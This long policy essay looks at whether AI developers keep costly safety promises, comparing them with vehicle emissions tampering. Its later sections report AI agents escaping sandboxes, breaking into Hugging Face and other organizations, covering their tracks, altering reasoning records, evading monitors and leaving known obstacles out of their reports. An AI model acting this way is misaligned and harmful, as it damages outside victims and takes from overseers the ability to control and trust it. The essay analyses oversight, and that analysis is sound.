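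### Costs that better engineering cannot remove

Computing costs and false alarms have fallen because engineers found ways to check the same activity with less work. Preparing a model for release has also become faster. Leike wrote that this took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time of his essay, because the company could reuse much of its code and data. He did not expect this pace to last, because more capable models would eventually need new methods.

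Withholding a capability is different, because the safeguard itself takes something away from legitimate users. If a model won't help people break into computer systems, it also won't help security staff test their own. A better classifier can distinguish requests that look different, and a company can give verified professionals more access. But if a defender and an attacker send the same words and the company doesn't know who they are, it has to help both or refuse both.

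The main cost of delaying a release is the sales the developer loses while it waits. If a model would bring in $100 million a month, a three-month delay could cost $300 million in sales, however cheap the safety tests are. Faster testing can shorten the delay only while the developer is waiting for test results. If the tests find a problem that must be solved before release, the delay lasts until somebody solves it, and competitors may release their own models in the meantime.

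Developers can afford a much higher tax on systems that they don't sell. Leike considered AI systems that do safety research. If the research would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise its cost to only 11 percent. But if safety research fell behind, he wrote, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would require very difficult coordination. Reducing the tax would not remove that delay, so companies or governments would have to be willing to accept it, which is Christiano's other option.

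## Whether AI developers keep safety promises that become costly

Christiano's option of accepting the tax would require developers to hold back models they could sell. Several have promised in writing to do so if their safeguards fall short. There is reason to doubt they will, because in the earlier two-firm example, a firm that keeps its safeguard while the other drops its own does worst. The useful evidence comes from cases in which keeping a promise required a company to give up time, sales or a lead over competitors.

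### Early pledges to governments

In 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average was 17 percent for the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero.

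At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by February 2025. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The signatories promised to publish a framework, which costs little. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Keeping that promise could be very expensive, but it is hard to tell whether a company has kept it, because the companies themselves set the thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed one.

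### How two companies loosened their own rules

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or lower, whatever its competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

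A promise to keep a safeguard only while competitors keep theirs can sometimes protect people better than an unconditional promise. If two firms each know that the other will drop the safeguard in response, and that both would then be worse off, the threat may keep them careful. With many developers, though, one careless firm could be enough to release all the others from their promises.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for one tester of GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Nobody outside the company could check whether the shorter tests missed more problems.

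Anthropic kept the promise in its policy for at least one release, though this meant waiting only a few days. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though competitors were preparing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. The tests took almost a week and found the model less dangerous than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg.

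A year later, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version had committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Firstpost reports that version 3, released on February 24, 2026, removed this commitment. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming and technology site, Anthropic now says it will "delay" development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This rule would not require a delay if Anthropic believed it was behind, however great the risk.

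Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI, was a collective action problem: the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

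Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could build up slowly, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Vaughan described a similar pattern at NASA, where each review started from the damage accepted in the previous one.

Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, had defended such revisions in advance. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases quickly and then improves. He expected the commitments to be vague and to change as companies learned more.

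This is a good defence when a company has learned something about the danger. But Anthropic's main reason was its competitors, and it already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company that is behind its competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious after their agents broke into outside organizations. In August 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, while it improved security and monitoring. It said it would slow down again if it could not ensure enough control, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training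 environments for several weeks.

On September 20, OpenAI found that a model in training had reached the internet and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

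OpenAI had teams of agents search for ways out of its training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed them and decided to train its most advanced models offline until it has adequate safeguards. The models practise on stored copies of web pages.

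This restores some of the isolation that Yudkowsky and Soares said developers would not keep. It may last longer than total isolation would, because the model can still learn to browse and customers lose nothing. But OpenAI did not publicly describe the restart until late October, about three weeks afterward, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to follow a voluntary pause as it happens.

OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

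### The model OpenAI released instead

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, two days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

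OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, focused on performance and on prices 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI made its safety case in a system card, a document describing a model's risks and test results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability and "High" for biological and chemical weapons. It was the first model OpenAI had released to reach "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" and tightened its internal security.

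The model's own behavior had not clearly improved. On most tests of whether it follows people's intentions, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. But it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its reasoning. OpenAI had also found that the model was easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and changed what the model refuses.

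OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and the extra weeks did not fully solve that kind of problem. The case for releasing GPT-6.2 therefore rests more on the safeguards around the model than on better behavior. Good safeguards can make a risky model safe to use, but GPT-6.2 has become better at getting past one of them.

### November 30, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for controlling the pace of AI on November 30. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, in the largest stock market listing on record.

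In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies must slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

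For now, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve its successors. Amodei, the company's head, wants the law to make the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a computer model of AI progress and got these median delays:

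| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
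| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because other research continues, so pretraining can use better methods when it starts. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. He also favors pausing AI research altogether, so he may be inclined to find small steps inadequate.

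His figures measure only lost time. Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows human values and intentions). If that work succeeds, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. The delay could also cost Anthropic sales if the product reaches customers later, even though research has barely slowed.

METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it previously would have made in 92. Amodei nevertheless called the delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

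In OpenAI's statement, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

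OpenAI wrote that to pass the first threshold, a developer should have to show above all that people can monitor its model. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a model that was better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring. OpenAI may have proposed this test because it had seen the problem in its own models. But its statement did not explain what would happen to a developer that failed the test.

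### Ten decisions in order

The table marks a promise as "kept" if a company followed its existing policy despite some disadvantage to itself, and as "strengthened" if the company accepted a restriction that its published policy did not clearly require.

| Date | Company | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for tests | Kept |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Made its requirements depend partly on competitors | Weakened |
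| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reportedly cut some testing from months to days | Weakened |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Postponed a downloadable model for more tests | Kept |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause | Weakened |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused part of its training for two weeks | Strengthened |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Halted some tests and paused riskier training | Strengthened |
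| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training for 11 days, then trained offline | Strengthened |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Strengthened |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining and adopted a 14-day wait | Strengthened |

The July 2025 decision, described in Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, concerned a model that people could run on their own computers. Altman explained that the company could not take back the weights once it released them.

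That makes two promises kept, three weakened and five strengthened. Some of these classifications are judgment calls, and the count is probably too favorable to the companies, because they tend to announce their delays but not the tests they skip. OpenAI's and Anthropic's framework revisions changed the rules for every later model, whereas most of the strengthening consisted of temporary pauses. Offline training and the 14-day wait could affect many future models, but both are provisional.

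### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26. Companies can be sued if a prospectus misleads investors, so it can reveal commercial pressures that a public essay leaves out. The prospectus's list of risks takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length alone is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is, because companies commonly list every risk they can think of, as an expert on stock market listings noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

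Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft of the filing in which Anthropic said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It also said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic had separately reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

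Anthropic also has large fixed costs. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, it has agreed to buy about $475 billion of computing over the next decade and cannot cancel most of those agreements. That averages about $5.5 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use the computers for other work during a delay, but it still needs the revenue to pay for them.

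The prospectus also warns that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If five companies are equally likely to cause such an incident and one halves its own risk, the total risk falls by only 10 percent. That company pays for an improvement that benefits all five, so a careful developer has a commercial reason to want rules for everyone.

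Outside shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic less careful. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single share controlled collectively by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on normal matters. But outside shareholders also can't hold the founders to their promises. Michael Hiltzik points out in his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that investors have to take the founders' good intentions on faith.

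Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the pretraining delay on its own, so it went somewhat further than he had expected, at least for six weeks.

### A voluntary accord and a call for law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. An outside audit could reveal lapses that researchers missed when they scored the 2023 commitments from public disclosures. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that fails an audit faces embarrassment but no fine.

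Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. He concluded that only a law could ensure that all the developers comply. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. But the companies write these frameworks and can revise them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a document for this law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company puts its more demanding promises in the document that the law does not cover, the state can enforce only the easier ones.

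### Why the companies slowed down

Observers disagree about why the companies have become more cautious. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes interpretations of Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September, that range from a marketing ploy before the listing to a sincere proposal that does not go nearly far enough. The motive matters because it affects what would make the companies stop being cautious. A quiet year may be enough if they are reacting to a recent scare, but it might not be if they are acting from conviction.

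Incidents best explain when developers changed their promises. Developers weakened three of the promises in the table, all before the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, and strengthened five, all afterward. OpenAI began its September pause when it discovered another escape. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote in his September essay that he wanted a slower pace because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The November delay fits less well, since Amodei said no specific incident had caused it.

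Amodei supported regulation before the break-ins. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A year earlier he had argued that the law might have to require openness about safety because companies' incentives could change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He was discussing disclosure, but the same reasoning applies to the pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped eight months later. This record suggests that he sincerely wants binding rules, but it does not show that Anthropic will restrain itself without them.

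Fear of lawsuits may also play a part. But a company concerned mainly with liability would probably want immunity for following safety rules, and Amodei proposes that companies remain liable even when they comply. He would hold them responsible only if they failed to take reasonable care, though, so a well-documented delay could help a company persuade a court that it had been careful.

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of this in 2025. The suspicion grew in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including whether federal rules would override state laws. In November Amodei argued that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

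But the waiting period he proposes would also restrict Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's best model in mid-November was level with OpenAI's on one overall index and three points ahead on another. A company with a leading model has the most to lose from a rule against using that model to build the next one. Testing and auditing rules, by contrast, would be harder for a small competitor to afford.

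A developer can also benefit from a safety practice it believes in. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He wants caution to attract good staff, so Anthropic's benefit from it doesn't prove that the caution is insincere.

Investors did not seem worried by the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have pushed the price up. But if investors do come to reward caution, outsiders will find it even harder to tell why a company is being careful.

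Future decisions could provide better evidence:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Conviction | A company extends a delay after a competitor pulls ahead |
| Fear of liability | It seeks immunity for following the rules, or keeps only safeguards that help it in court |
| Response to incidents | It relaxes safeguards after a quiet year without having improved its monitoring |
| Advantage over competitors | It supports a rule while leading and opposes the same rule after falling behind |

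In January 2027, Anthropic faces an early test when it must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining. If they fall short and a competitor has just released a better model, another delay would be strong evidence of conviction. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because the safety work might have succeeded. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic had set and whether it had changed it during the delay.

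## Whether missing safeguards are noticed in time

Outsiders often can't see whether a company is keeping its safeguards. Yet all three hopeful views depend on somebody noticing that a safeguard is missing and restoring it before serious harm occurs.

The time available to notice and restore a missing safeguard depends on how dangerous its absence is. Suppose that without the safeguard there is a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each week. The chance that an accident has happened before the safeguard is restored is 2 percent after one week, 23 percent after 13 weeks, and 65 percent after a year.

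Vehicle emission controls are a good test because the US government has tried several times to measure how often people remove them. A driver who removes them saves money or gains engine power, while other people breathe most of the extra pollution. The driver has little reason to restore them, and hardly anyone else can tell they are gone.

### Looking under the hood

From the mid-1970s, most new American cars had a catalytic converter, which breaks down pollutants in the exhaust. Lead ruins the catalyst, so these cars needed unleaded gasoline, which usually cost more. A driver who bought leaded fuel saved a little on every tank, and the car still ran.

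The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985) reported that inspectors for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities for missing or disabled smog controls. They found obvious tampering in 22 percent of the vehicles, and 14 percent were running on leaded gasoline that they weren't built for. Some vehicles may have had both problems, so the two figures can't be added.

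EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) had used the same categories. It counted a vehicle as "tampered" if somebody had removed or disabled at least one control device, and as "arguably tampered" if this was possible but not clear-cut.

| | 1979 survey | Survey published in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,499 | 4,426 |
| Tampered | 18.0% | 22% |
| Arguably tampered | 46.5% | 29% |
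| Malfunctioning | 2.2% | 4% |
| No problem found | 33.3% | 45% |

Clear tampering rose by 4 percentage points, but the clear and doubtful cases together fell from 64.5 to 51 percent. Tampering may have become more common, or inspectors may have become more willing to call a doubtful case tampering. Between the two surveys, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reported that an EPA survey of 1,800 cars in six states had found tampering in more than a quarter of them. The surveys are better evidence that tampering was common than that it was increasing. Even trained inspectors with the hood open often couldn't tell whether someone had disabled a device on purpose.

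In *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979), GAO, the federal government's auditor, doubted that federal officials could stop tampering and fuel switching. It pointed out that the problem began after cars left the factory, and cars spread among millions of owners are harder to inspect than cars on an assembly line. GAO thought active enforcement would need a large staff and would probably be impractical at the federal level, so it put more hope in a public awareness campaign.

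### Counting trucks from sales records

Modern diesel pickups monitor their own emission controls and turn on the "check engine" light when something is wrong. People who remove the controls therefore install software, known as a delete tune, that reprograms the engine and keeps the light off even though the controls are missing.

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that 352,109 pickups had lost their emissions controls between 2009 and 2019. The agency did not inspect the trucks. It used sales records it had gathered while investigating companies that sold delete tunes, and it counted each sale as one truck because sellers usually lock each tune to a single vehicle.

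Some of the records came from distributors that handled only part of a product's sales. EPA assumed that these records covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of the total, depending on how many other sellers it could find. If a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and EPA assumed 50 percent coverage, EPA counted 2,000 trucks. These adjustments raised the estimate to 557,478, so about 37 percent of the final figure comes from assumptions about missing sales.

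The total is about 15 percent of the 3.8 million diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later that were registered in 2016, roughly the group that originally had such controls. EPA stressed that this was not an estimate of tampering nationwide. The true number could be higher, because the agency left out 12 products for which it had no sales data, as well as trucks whose owners had disabled only some of the controls. But some of the tampered trucks may have been scrapped by 2016, so 15 percent may be too high as a share of trucks on the road.

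EPA expected the tampered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their remaining lives, equivalent to putting more than 9 million additional pickups with working controls on the road. Half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old, so old age and worn-out parts probably explain little of it.

Most owners still left the controls alone, although they got almost none of the benefit. This fits the designers' view, since removing built-in equipment takes money and effort. But with emissions this high, a minority of owners can undo much of what the majority achieves.

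Direct checks have found widely varying rates of tampering. Fulper, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Efforts to Identify and Quantify the Prevalence and Emissions Impact*, describe EPA tests of all 67 medium and heavy trucks at a Colorado auction. Three had possibly been tampered with, compared with ten out of 51 in one New Jersey group. Colorado bans the sale of tampered vehicles, which may have kept some of them away from the auction. In earlier trials, scanning tools designed to check a truck in under three minutes identified tampering with a 94 percent success rate. Finding a missing control has become much easier, provided somebody has the authority and staff to scan the truck.

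### Why owners had little to fear

EPA concentrated on companies that made, sold or installed the devices, since one case against a manufacturer could affect thousands of trucks. Even these companies were hard to find, because many sold online nationwide and some kept the business out of their records. The agency looked to state governments to reduce demand among truck owners.

In 2020, the maximum federal penalty for an individual owner who removed the filter was $4,819. The trucker Lewie Pugh told EPA in 2022 that he had replaced the filter system on one truck for $6,000 each time, according to Land Line's *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers*. If c is $6,000 and f is $4,819 in the inequality c < p·h + q·f, an owner would save money by removing the filter even if the maximum fine were certain. If the chance of a fine were one in 100, q·f would be only about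 $48.

Companies faced larger penalties. EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from fiscal year 2020 to 2023 and completed 189 cases, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The 172 civil cases brought in $55.5 million, an average of about $323,000 each. The other 17 were criminal and led to a combined 54 months in prison, a penalty that a profitable seller can't treat as a business expense the way it can a fine.

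### Looser enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks. On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop criminal cases over devices that disable these controls. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. The department adopted a defense argument that tampering with a vehicle's monitoring software is only a civil offense, though EPA's career lawyers disagreed.

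The change also helped Rudy's Performance Parts, which was already serving its sentence. In March a court ended the company's probation and canceled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

Tampering is still illegal, and the government can still seek civil penalties. In June, a Trump memorandum on the "freedom to fix" vehicles told EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) concluded that the memorandum and EPA's guidance up to early July added little to a policy that already tolerated such repairs, which restore controls rather than remove them.

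EPA's plans for diesel exhaust fluid could matter more. Many diesel engines need this fluid to break down nitrogen oxides. If the tank runs dry or the system develops a fault, the engine's software limits the truck's power or speed until the driver deals with it. The software can therefore detect a missing safeguard on every truck without an inspector. But like the seat-belt interlock of 1974, it can also penalize people who have done nothing wrong. Truckers and farmers have complained for years about faults that left them stranded.

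In August 2025 EPA urged manufacturers to update the software to prevent sudden shutdowns. In July 2026 it proposed ending the slowdowns altogether (Wolfe, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, 2026). In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026), eight environmental and science groups objected that the slowdowns are the main way of ensuring compliance. They calculated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without diesel exhaust fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38 percent higher.

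For that upper figure to be right, each truck without the fluid would have to emit about 20 times as much as a compliant one. That is plausible, because EPA measured increases of at least 30 times in pickups without any controls. But the 2 percent is an assumption, and nobody yet knows how many drivers would stop buying the fluid. A more reliable sensor would remove much of the truckers' complaint while keeping the automatic check.

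EPA has also rejected California's requirement that trucks from other states pass its emissions inspections, though California disputes the agency's authority to do so. If EPA wins on both points, it will have removed an automatic check and limited one of the inspections that might have replaced it.

### Eight weeks before the Hugging Face break-in came to light

Missing safeguards are harder for outsiders to notice in an unreleased AI model than in a truck, which an inspector can scan at an auction. When a company's employees test such a model, outsiders usually can't tell which safeguards are on, or even that the model exists. The public knows about the 2026 incidents mainly because the companies eventually found and disclosed them.

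The most serious incident began in OpenAI's research systems, where the company was training new models, including one meant only for internal research, and later testing their hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and, for many of these tasks, without internet access. They got around both restrictions and left one another messages on an improvised message board. In July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a test.

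The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| June 27 | Set off a monitoring alert | On-call staff traced it to the message board and let the test continue |
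| July 4–8 | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–12 | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, about eight weeks after the first internet access that its staff noticed. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

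OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products because a classifier that blocks hacking would also prevent staff from measuring how well the model can hack. That reason applies only to safeguards that block actions, since a monitor that just alerts staff would not have changed the test result. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. But recognizing a known attack afterward is easier than picking it out from thousands of harmless tests, and the report doesn't establish how many false alarms staff would have had to handle.

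More alerts would not have been enough. People at OpenAI noticed the problem in May and again in June, but those who led the response in July did not understand the message board's significance. They acted when a service stopped working, and fixed that service. This resembles the scattered decisions behind the ferry disaster Rasmussen analyzed more than the normalization of deviance at NASA, though the June 27 decision to let the test continue may have had elements of both.

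### Test machines that were online after all

In Anthropic's case, a basic safeguard was missing without anyone realizing it. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, were testing Claude's hacking abilities on machines that were connected to the internet. Both companies believed the machines were offline and told Claude so. Claude attacked what it took to be a simulated network and compromised three real organizations.

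The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything, according to Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined "Responsible AI"*. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests the day it found records suggesting a problem, but until then the belief that the test machines were offline had made a break-in seem impossible. Trying to reach an outside website from a test machine before each session could have exposed the mistake in seconds.

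Claude was also running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public models. These would have been a second barrier, and losing one barrier is most dangerous when people wrongly rely on the other.

Another incident shows that finding a problem and reporting it can each be delayed. In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. A strict reporting deadline might have shortened the delay in reporting, but not the delay in finding the problem.

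All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually discovered. The average leaves out undiscovered incidents, whose delays are still growing, so it probably understates the typical delay.

### How common the gap is

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned about safeguards on internal models at a briefing in Washington on September 29. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside AI companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name any.

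Chan's remark does not measure how often companies leave safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that they left them off in the tests that led to break-ins, but they may protect everyday internal work better. Chan also raised a problem with relying on published safety tests. Companies usually test a model in the form they plan to release, but employees may be using it with fewer restrictions long before then.

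Even afterward, investigators may not be able to tell clearly what happened. Manning said the Hugging Face agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". Software that keeps a tampered truck's warning light off hides the tampering in a similar way, but inspectors can check the truck with equipment its owner does not control.

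### Reporting incidents

The evaluation group METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies. A shared record could help one company recognize a pattern that another had missed.

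Reporting can also give companies an incentive to monitor poorly or conceal incidents. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One monitors its agents well and reports 18, while the other finds and reports four. If regulators or journalists judge them by the number of reports, the careful company looks more than four times as dangerous. To counter this, rules would have to penalize poor monitoring and concealment more than an honest report.

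Reporting rules would also have to cover internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A law triggered by a product launch would not apply to such a model, regardless of how much damage it did.

### Audits and inspectors on site

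An independent audit can find a missing safeguard before it causes an incident. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, and their value will depend partly on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks the settings on one random day a year has about a 15 percent chance of picking a day during a 55-day lapse like the one at OpenAI. An auditor who examines complete logs for the whole year could find every recorded lapse, but a year-end audit would find them about six months late on average. Such an audit can deter a company from leaving safeguards off for long, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking somebody.

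An outside evaluator working inside the company could notice missing safeguards sooner. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A promise of access leaves open which systems the evaluators can see, whether they can watch tests in progress, and whom they can tell about what they find.

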